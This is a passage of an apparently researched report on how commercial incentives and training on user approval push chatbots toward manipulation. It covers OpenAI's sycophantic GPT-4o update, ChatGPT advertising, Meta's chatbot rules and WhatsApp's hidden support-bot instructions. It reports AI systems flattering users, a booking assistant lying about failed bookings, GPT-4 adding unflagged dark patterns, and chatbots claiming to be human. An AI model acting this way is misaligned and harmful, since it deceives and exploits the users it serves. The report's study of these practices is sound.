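The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe it in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful of the best. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's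 tone tried HH and thought it felt off, because it was too keen to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on 25 April.

Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

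On 29 April, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The automated test results looked fine, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and the company overruled them because users in the A/B tests liked it.

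This assessment was early, and it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal because the company made several changes at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company reached the firmer conclusion that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI's account differs from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting on two points. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI also wrote that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", but did not mention that daily return rates had counted in HH's favour. Its product team had tracked how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate of return was an important measure.

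OpenAI's rollback didn't get rid of the flattery. It brought back GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and that engineers trained the model on their choices. One person who worked on GPT-4o described the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump". People liked the model more, but early versions that relied heavily on this method hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some of that difference may be harmless, since an answer can be clearer or friendlier without being more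 correct. Staff had warned that overusing these preference signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testers, and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back on delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside experts who compared it with GPT-4o judged it safer.

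Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman ordered employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from it. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers.

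OpenAI's promise in January 2026 not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT leaves much of this problem unaddressed. Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily, and a company can pursue both results without trying to lengthen sessions.

### Deceptive designs that nobody asked for

Some manipulative design may need no approval signal. The clearest example is the websites that Krauß and colleagues (2025) had language models build, which contained dark patterns even though the prompts were neutral. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model, GPT-4, didn't warn developers about the dark patterns it had put in. In an experiment, Guo and colleagues used this tendency to generate dark patterns, which they inserted into 55 real consumer websites. Most of the 29 human participants didn't notice the additions.

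If the model was imitating the countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes on real shopping sites, the training text is enough to explain its behavior. But GPT-4 had also been trained on human preferences, so the finding doesn't rule out a contribution from training on approval. The evidence on sycophancy also leaves the role of approval unclear. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that a later attempt to reproduce this on OpenAI's models failed.

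Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, suggest that deception could also arise without bad intent. They argue that a developer who aims only for a friendly, easy-to-use chatbot will give it the human manner that leads people to mistake it for a companion. No experiment backs this argument.

Commercial incentives still play some part when a model imitates designs from its training data. The shops whose pages it learned from presumably used countdown timers because they increased sales. The model can then reproduce the design for a business that never considered it.

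### A rival explanation or the same one?

The two views can easily be combined. A company that needs to grow picks a signal, such as whether users return each day, and training reinforces whatever behavior raises it. On this reading, the revenue model has its effect through training. The GPT-4o episode fits fairly well. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so ads can't have been the direct cause, but OpenAI was under heavy pressure to get more people to use and pay for its product.

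Other evidence fits the profit explanation less well. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained lied about failed bookings and talked people out of trips. A travel company that earns commission would want neither, since it makes no sale in either case. The model behaved this way because users preferred it to an error message. The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model also goes wrong without any profit motive. They point out that a browser plug-in designed only to help its user would make the same mistake if it could learn only from the user's clicks.

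The training view also has gaps, because user approval explains flattery and false reassurance much better than it explains obstruction or paid steering. Users have no reason to reward a cancellation process with a dozen screens, or a chatbot that hides a better product behind a sponsored one. El and Zou's sales experiment can't separate the effect of approval from that of revenue, because they trained models on purchases, which are both a form of approval and a source of revenue.

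Better evidence would have to separate the effect of training on user feedback from companies' reasons for doing it. To measure the effect, a developer could train the same model twice, with and without user feedback, and compare how often each version flatters or misleads people. To study the reasons, researchers could compare companies' chatbots with one from a nonprofit that trains on the same kind of feedback. If the nonprofit's chatbot were just as sycophantic, revenue would matter mainly as one of several motives for collecting thumbs-up clicks.

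Internal records would help most because they could show whether OpenAI gave user signals more weight after it introduced ads in 2026, and whether it has ever rejected a version that users preferred for its flattery. The October 2025 memo suggests that growth targets regained their importance within months of the rollback, but it doesn't show whether those targets changed what engineers trained the model to do.

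## The case that competition and user choice limit manipulation

Opponents of new regulation argue that a company that manipulates people loses customers and its good name. They therefore doubt that a company can treat its users badly and still keep them, which is what people assume when they blame revenue or training for manipulation. They also argue that advertising pays for access many people couldn't otherwise afford. They think that people who use a product a lot mostly do so because they like it, and that "addictive design" has no medical basis. If they are right, companies may still be tempted to manipulate people, but the harm will usually be too small to justify new laws.

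The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that is friendly to the technology industry and gets some of its funding from it, makes several of these arguments. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. This funding doesn't make ITIF's claims wrong, but it is a reason to check them.

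ITIF supports some regulation. In its August report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states and warns that a patchwork of laws would be hard to comply with and do little for children. Ambrose advises against banning targeted advertising, regulating time limits, "scapegoating" sycophancy and perpetuating the "addiction" narrative. But Ambrose also says that recent child suicides and violence show a clear need for effective rules on children's safety, and calls for mandatory disclosure of paid content.

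### Leaving a bad product

Chatbots are easy to replace. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can put the same question to Claude or Gemini a minute later for free. Leaving a social network is harder because friends stay behind. OpenAI also loses $96 a year when a ChatGPT Go subscriber leaves. When users complained about the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, faster than any legislature could have acted and without a regulator having to step in.

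The same episode also shows the argument's main weakness. Users had preferred the flattering version in tests, and some later found the less flattering GPT-5 cold. When people are free to switch products, they can leave over honesty as well as flattery. Competition therefore limits designs that annoy people better than it limits designs that please them at their own expense.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

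ChatGPT is the biggest current test of whether a company will keep its promises to users when breaking them would make money. In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and, according to Storyboard18, said ads should only be a "last resort". By January 2026, OpenAI was under financial pressure. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites leaked internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of the year.

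OpenAI announced ads in the free and Go tiers on 16 January and said it would not show them to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18. The table compares its other main promises with its position in late 2026, as stated in its *Ad policies* and its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| Promise in January 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | Same promise. OpenAI says that separate systems run the ads and that the chat model can't see them by default |
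| Clear labels, and separation from answers | Same promise. A new picture format also appears while ChatGPT generates an image |
| Conversations stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells them users' data | Same promise. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks |
| Users can turn off personalisation and can always find a way to avoid ads | Same promise. Free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools |
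| No ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" | Narrower. General medical, legal and financial questions can carry ads, but personal health conversations can't |
| No optimising for time spent | Same promise |

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February. Each brand in the first group had to commit at least $200,000, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. In May, OpenAI introduced a self-service site and let advertisers bid for clicks, according to Marketing Brew's *OpenAI is allowing financial services brands into the ChatGPT ads pilot*. By the end of August, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

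OpenAI has also changed how it says it chooses ads. In February, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* said that if several advertisers were eligible, the company would show the most relevant one first. Its help page now says that advertisers' bids count too. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what a user wants over several messages and runs the auction. With personalisation on, the system can also draw on past chats and memory. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version in which users must opt in.

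The promise about sensitive topics has changed the most. In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice. A spokesperson told Marketing Brew that suitable contexts might include general questions about exercise, diet or budgeting. OpenAI also added personal health conversations to its list of protected contexts, which currently includes grief, loneliness and unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Users may now see an ad when they ask how to eat more fibre, but should not see one when they ask about their own diabetes. This distinction is reasonable, but it isn't what OpenAI promised in January. The launch post still contained the old promise in August, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

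The same article describes a test in which SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking tools, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the US in July. Ads appeared on 26% of them, and on 29% of those SE Ranking classed as healthcare. The prompts were shopping queries, so the results don't show that OpenAI broke its rules on personal health. But about 14% of the ads were no closer to the user's prompt than to a random one, a poor result given that OpenAI promised "truly relevant" ads.

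### Competing on the absence of ads

In February 2026, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The company pledged in *Claude is a space to think* that users would see no sponsored links beside their chats, no answers influenced by advertisers and no product placements they hadn't asked for. It gave the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly: an assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress and habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from answers encourage a company to maximise use, and that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it. OpenAI's looser rules fit that prediction, although a careful company might also start with strict rules and relax them as it learned more.

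Anthropic's pledge to refuse ads was still on its website in mid-October. It is real evidence of competition on trust, because Anthropic expected enough people to care about ads to justify a Super Bowl campaign. But Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would. It also left itself room to change its mind, promising only to be transparent about its reasons. The pledge doesn't cover flattery or attempts to keep people subscribed. Anthropic writes that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer", but any subscription company also has an incentive to keep its customers.

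Other companies do run ads in their assistants. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists ads in Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus. Ads don't seem to have hurt ChatGPT much. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion weekly users in August and 1.2 billion in October, while it was expanding ads to more countries. People may find labelled ads acceptable, as defenders of the market would expect. But ChatGPT might have grown faster without ads, and many of its users were in places where ads had just launched or hadn't launched yet.

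### Why reputation depends on detection

Users can see a labelled ad and decide whether they mind it, but it's much harder for them to tell whether an answer favours one hotel because its owner paid. A chatbot's advice is often what economists call a "credence good", a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, as with some car repairs.

Suppose that hidden steering earns a company an extra amount *g* per user each year, that a user notices with probability *d*, and that a user who notices leaves and costs the company *L*. Steering pays if

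*g* > *d* × *L*

If steering earns $2 per user and losing a Go subscriber costs $96, steering is profitable as long as fewer than about 2.1% of users notice, even if every user would be furious to find out.

Defenders of the market can reply that users don't have to catch the company themselves, because a journalist, a researcher or a former employee can alert all of them at once. If the chance of exposure is 10% each year and a quarter of users would leave after it, the expected loss is $2.40 per user, which is enough to deter the company. Concern for reputation can therefore discourage hidden practices too, provided that outsiders have a decent chance of finding them.

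Outsiders currently lack access to AI companies' training data and methods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that without this access, users can't check whether a company has adjusted its answers to favour a product. Schneier on Security argues that companies can compete by being trustworthy, but only if they keep their commitments "consistently and verifiably". It also mentions widespread speculation among users who believe they have seen paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. If people can't tell honest companies from dishonest ones, they will suspect both, and honesty will be less profitable. Independent audits would therefore strengthen market discipline, so people who trust markets have good reason to support them. Experiments could measure how often users notice steering without audits.

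### Paying for free access

OpenAI defends ads as a way to serve people who can't pay. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January that the company's mission was for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'*, 2026). In August, ads brought in at most about $1 a year per weekly user, compared with $96 for a Go subscription. For someone who can't afford Go, a few ads for meal kits are a good deal. Ichihashi and Kim's finding that users can be better off with free services than with paid ones also supports this argument.

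Free access justifies ads but not deceptive ones, since a labelled ad for hot sauce below a recipe also brings in money. Users may also pay for "free" access without noticing, through mistaken purchases, as naive users do in the model by Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues. At $1 per user, OpenAI has a lot of room to earn more from each person, so the first year of ads may not be a good guide to later years.

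### Does heavy use show that people value a product?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. By this reasoning, someone who chooses to spend two hours a day with a chatbot values it. Two experiments on older products show that this inference can be wrong.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tracked how long about 2,000 US adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. For three weeks, they offered a random group $50 for each hour cut from average daily use. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, its use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

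Allcott and colleagues also gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on their phones, without paying them to use it. This group cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who already spent as much time as they wanted would have no use for such a limit. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

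Both sides can use that number, since nearly a third is a lot of unwanted time but self-control problems don't explain the rest. The limits also worked without any change to the apps, which fits ITIF's preference for giving people better controls. However, the participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use during the pandemic, and the experiment didn't cover chatbots.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks, with real payments at stake. If other students stayed on the platform, the average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university,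 including the user's own. The average user would pay $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. Many students were using the apps mainly because everyone else was, and would have preferred that nobody did.

This trap probably matters less for chatbots, because a person who deletes a companion app doesn't miss social events. The self-control problem seems more likely to carry over, particularly to companions that send messages late at night, but measuring it would require a similar experiment on chatbots. Heavy use is some evidence that people value a product, but weaker evidence when they try to cut back and fail.

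### Whether "addictive design" is a real category

In November 2026, ITIF criticised a European Commission proposal to regulate addictive design (ITIF, 2026). Patrick Grady, ITIF's head of European tech policy, called addictive design a "made-up category". Grady argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission had cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that it had confused addiction with attention. Grady also asked whether books and television would count as addictive if the test is "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

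Grady is right that social media addiction is not an established diagnosis. The World Health Organization does recognise gaming disorder, so a diagnosis can involve a digital product, but this gives little evidence about which features cause the disorder. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* cites reports that link social media, gaming platforms and addictive features with depression, suicidal thoughts and lost sleep in children. Causation could run in either direction, since unhappy children may also spend more time online.

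The better reply is that a product can harm people without giving them a disorder. The people who cut their screen time in *Digital Addiction* didn't need a diagnosis to want less of it, and someone who pays for six extra months because they can't find the cancel button has lost money whatever their mental health. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein (2025) made a related argument to the US Senate, testifying that decades of research on adolescent development already identify urgent risks from AI, so lawmakers needn't wait for long-term studies. His argument is more persuasive for children than for adults, and it supports general caution better than it supports a ban on any particular feature.

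Grady's question about books is harder to answer, because a novelist also wants readers to stay up too late, and many readers are glad they did. One difference is that a chatbot company can test thousands of replies on its users and keep the ones that make it hardest to stop, but streaming services run experiments too. A rule against causing "compulsive" use needs some way to tell people who can't stop from people who are enjoying themselves, a distinction that a rule against hiding the cancel button doesn't require.

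## What platforms' data practices and records show

If revenue models shape AI products, companies that sell ads should treat people's conversations differently from companies that sell subscriptions, and their employees should sometimes explain why. Privacy policies, leaked rules and regulators' inquiries make it possible to check both. These records are fairly good evidence of what companies do. They are weaker evidence of motives, since few managers write down that they made a decision for money, and they contain very little about what happens to users afterwards.

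### The social media precedent

In December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies that ran social media or video services, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Discord and WhatsApp, to explain what they did with personal data. The FTC's September 2024 report, *A Look Behind the Screens*, describes companies that held data on their users and on people who had never signed up. Some of the data came from data brokers, and in some cases the companies could keep it indefinitely. Some did not delete everything when a user asked them to. People had little or no way to stop automated systems from using their data.

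The companies were required to answer the FTC, so their answers are strong evidence of what they did. The FTC also argued that targeted advertising, the main source of revenue for many of them, gave them a reason to collect as much data as possible. It inferred this from how the companies earned their money. Most of the nine sold ads, so the FTC had few companies to compare them with. The answers also covered 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

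### Meta's use of AI chats for advertising

A social network has to infer from someone's clicks on dog pictures that they may own a dog, but people tell chatbots such things directly, along with secrets and medical problems, as Belli points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026). Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, asks what ads a chatbot will show someone who has just confided in it.

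Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI products to choose which ads and posts they see on its apps. In its announcement, Meta (2025) gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and may then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that Meta uses both typed and spoken conversations, including those held through its Ray-Ban Display glasses.

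Meta promised not to base ads on conversations about topics such as health, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, and trade union membership. Debt, divorce and loneliness are not on the list, although the words "such as" mean that other topics may also be exempt. Chats on WhatsApp affect ads on Meta's other apps only if the user has linked the accounts.

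Meta confirmed to the news service MLex that users couldn't opt out of having their AI chatbot conversations used to personalize ads, as Hersey and Figueiredo reported in *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads* (2025). People can adjust which ads they see, but anyone who didn't want their conversations used had to stop using Meta AI. By August 2026 Meta had begun to offer an "Incognito Chat" mode that stores no data, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), but it helps only people who think to turn it on before they start talking.

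At the launch, Meta left out the UK, the EU and South Korea, which all have strict data protection laws, but it hoped to extend the practice everywhere. In November 2026 it launched Muse, an AI agent, in the UK. The ICO, which enforces UK data protection law, had told Meta beforehand that people must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, according to its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. The statement doesn't mention advertising, so it leaves open whether conversations with Muse will affect the ads that British users see.

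In June 2026 Meta announced that it would also personalise its chatbot's answers with data from other companies' apps and websites, which it had previously used for ads. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that users can turn the personalisation off but that Meta will still collect the data. Someone who has been looking at running shoes might get a different answer to a question about getting fit. It is hard to say whether that answer would be worse, since the personalisation could save them from having to explain that they run.

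Meta has a clear commercial motive for using chats. Roytburg reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that Meta AI would eventually earn money through ads or subscriptions. That motive is not in itself a reason to manipulate people in conversations, but Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Roytburg that the policy gives Meta a reason to keep people chatting, and that the chatbot might start nudging them to disclose things that make them easier to target. Meta replied that it was focused on "building a great consumer experience" and would not put ads inside the conversations. Bender's prediction follows from the incentives, but the announcement is not evidence that Meta has changed how the chatbot talks.

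Microsoft had a similar plan before Meta. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) describes its plan for ads in Copilot that would draw on the whole conversation instead of the latest prompt. OpenAI, as described earlier, can use past chats to choose ads if the user leaves personalisation on. Unsurprisingly, the companies that use conversations for ads are the ones that sell ads, but this is still the most direct link between revenue and practice in these records.

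### Who trains on users' conversations

The link is much weaker for training. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), all at Stanford, compared the May 2025 privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had to read 28 documents because the companies had scattered important details across help pages and supplementary notices. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface.

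Anthropic was the last of these companies to train on users' conversations by default. Until September 2025, it did so only if the user had switched this on. Wheeler reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) that Anthropic would now use conversations unless the user switched the setting off. Anthropic describes the policy more gently in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, where it says it trains on chats "if you choose to allow us to". If the user leaves the setting on, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days.

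A shift to advertising can't explain why Anthropic changed the default, because the company had no ads before the change and has none now. A better explanation, from King and colleagues, is that companies have used up much of the text on the public web and need new sources. Every developer has this problem, however it earns money.

The table shows the data practices of six large chatbots in mid-2026, based on Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* and Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026*.

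| Chatbot | Where the money comes from | Trains on consumers' chats by default | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Subscriptions and ads | Yes | A switch in the settings |
| Claude | Subscriptions and business contracts | Yes | A switch in the settings |
| Copilot | Subscriptions and ads | Yes | A switch in the settings |
| Gemini | Subscriptions, at a company that lives mostly on ads | Yes | A switch that also stops Google from saving the chat history |
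| Grok | Subscriptions, with ads on the social network X | Yes | One switch for chats and another for posts on X |
| Meta AI | Ads on Meta's other apps | Yes | No simple way in the US, a formal objection in the EU and UK |

The defaults are identical, but refusing is harder at some companies than at others. Meta AI is the hardest to refuse and depends most on ads, which fits the theory. ChatGPT doesn't fit, because it now has ads but also has one of the clearest switches for refusing. Incogni, which sells a service that removes people's data from the web, scored 13 chatbots for privacy risk and ranked ChatGPT second best. The three worst were Meta AI, Copilot and Kimi, a Chinese chatbot. Microsoft and Meta did badly partly because their policies cover dozens of products without explaining which rules apply to which, a problem that can come from a company's size, whatever it sells.

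One of Incogni's findings does line up with advertising. The companies behind ChatGPT, Copilot and Meta AI, all of which sell ads, disclose that their iPhone apps use at least some data to help third-party advertisers. Again, how a company makes money seems to predict what it does with data better than whether it collects it.

The wording of the switch is also slightly manipulative. OpenAI labels it "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues call guilt-shaming because a user who declines appears to be letting other people down. Anthropic, which doesn't have ads as OpenAI does, uses nearly the same label, "Improve Claude for everyone", probably because both companies want the data.

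King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude business customers' data from training unless those customers opt in. Paying evidently isn't enough to get this better default, since Anthropic applies the same consumer default to paid and free users. Businesses have lawyers and trade secrets, and will take a large contract elsewhere if they dislike the terms. Individual subscribers can also leave, but they are less likely to have read the terms.

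These comparisons cover practices that companies disclose. They don't measure how many people switch the setting off, or whether those who leave it on are worse off. Some of these practices may also help users, since a model that learns from real conversations could give better answers.

Companies have continued to seek more user data. Axios reports that in the summer of 2026 Google decided to train by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search. OpenAI introduced an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites someone uses. Apple instead processes many requests on the device and keeps the content of the rest inaccessible to its staff. This fits the revenue explanation well, since Apple earns most of its money from selling devices. Defenders of the market would point out that Apple also advertises privacy as a reason to buy an iPhone.

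### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Companies write their public privacy policies knowing that regulators will read them, so their internal rules are more candid. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages that set out for Meta's staff and contractors what chatbot output was acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

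Meta's chatbot rules made it acceptable for a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules did not require chatbots' advice to be accurate, and they gave the claim that healing crystals treat late-stage colon cancer as an example of acceptable advice. They also did not prohibit a chatbot from telling users that it was a real person. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, said that the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

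The document sets out which outputs Meta permitted, not what its chatbots usually did, and it acknowledges that some of these outputs are far from ideal. But a company that allows its chatbot to claim to be human has accepted deception, whether or not it wants it. Reuters reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments, died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had insisted it was real.

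The evidence on motive comes from current and former employees, who told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Their account is secondhand, and Meta didn't comment on it. If it is accurate, it is among the clearest signs that pressure for engagement, not mere carelessness, loosened the rules.

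It is less clear that the pressure came from advertising. At the time, Meta showed no ads in its AI chats and did not yet use the chats to target ads elsewhere. It wanted to attract users first and earn money from the product later. OpenAI was in a similar position when it released its flattering GPT-4o update. A company that expects to earn money from a large audience has a reason to build one by almost any means, and it can choose between ads and subscriptions later.

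### The WhatsApp help chatbot

Another set of instructions became public by accident. On 8 October 2026 Dan Saltman, the founder of Redact, which sells tools for deleting social media posts, found text in WhatsApp's help pages that did not appear on screen. Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. WIRED reported the discovery on 19 October. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told WIRED that the text was instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had exposed it.

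*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reproduces the two most troubling blocks of these notes. One covered people who want to delete their account but have lost their phone or number, and so can't use the app, which is the only place WhatsApp lets them do it. The block instructed the chatbot to tell them that WhatsApp would automatically delete an inactive account after 120 days, or 365 days in the US. It also said: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

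The other block applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. From then on, the chatbot was to suggest a legal professional rather than refer to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, even if the user had brought them up. In its own European privacy policy, WhatsApp tells users that they can complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them this right.

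Most of the hidden text was harmless. The examples in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) are notes that pointed users to other support channels or explained that refunds go through the app store. Cornelißen also cites archived copies of the account deletion page, which show that the order about regulators was there on 9 October and gone by 18 October. By then WhatsApp had removed all 102 blocks.

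WhatsApp told WIRED that it wanted its support chatbots "not to offer legal advice". This is a reasonable defence of the second block, since a chatbot that misreads a privacy law could mislead a user and make the company liable. It is a weaker defence of the first, because telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice. If the chatbot followed the order, it deceived people by omission, since a person who hears only that they must wait up to a year may conclude that they have no other option.

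The instructions are unusually direct evidence of intended practice because they were written for the chatbot to follow. They don't show how often it followed them or whether anyone gave up on a complaint. They also have little to do with how WhatsApp earns money, since a person who can't get into their account sees no ads and buys nothing. The likelier benefit to the company is fewer complaints and less work for its support staff, which a company that earns its money from subscriptions would also want.

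Outsiders would probably never have seen these notes without the bug, so a single leak from Meta is no evidence that other companies' instructions are better.

### Companion chatbots and the FTC's orders

In September 2025 the FTC again used its power to demand information, ordering Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, how they test for harm to children, and what they do with personal information from the conversations. Some of these companies sell ads, some sell subscriptions and some sell both, so their answers could support a better comparison of business models than the social media study did.

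The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet. The social media report took almost four years, and if this one takes as long, it would appear in 2029. The orders show that the FTC suspected a connection between engagement and revenue, but they are not evidence that it found one. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, warns that the company could sell or license its large store of intimate conversations, some of them with very young users. Subscribers who trusted the service because it didn't rely on advertising may find that their chats belong to a company that does. How a company earns money today is therefore a limited guide to what will happen to its users' data.

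In November 2026, Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, also asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. Chatbots on Character.AI, Nomi and Kindroid said they were human or that they thought they were. Inflection AI's Pi said it was an AI. On the app Nastia, one chatbot said it was "not quite human" and another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood".

These are single exchanges, and some of the chatbots were playing characters. Someone who starts a conversation with a chatbot playing Oscar Wilde is unlikely to believe it when it says it is alive. The two answers on Nastia are the most useful because they came from the same company with the same business model, so the business model can't explain why they differ. The difference might come from the characters' instructions or from chance.

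### DarkBench across companies

DarkBench, the benchmark by Kran and colleagues mentioned earlier, comes closest to a systematic comparison of companies. It has 660 prompts, 110 for each of six behaviours:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or fostering a sense of friendship that keeps people coming back
- sycophancy
- anthropomorphism, or presenting itself as having human feelings or experiences
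- harmful generation
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text when asked only to summarise or rephrase it

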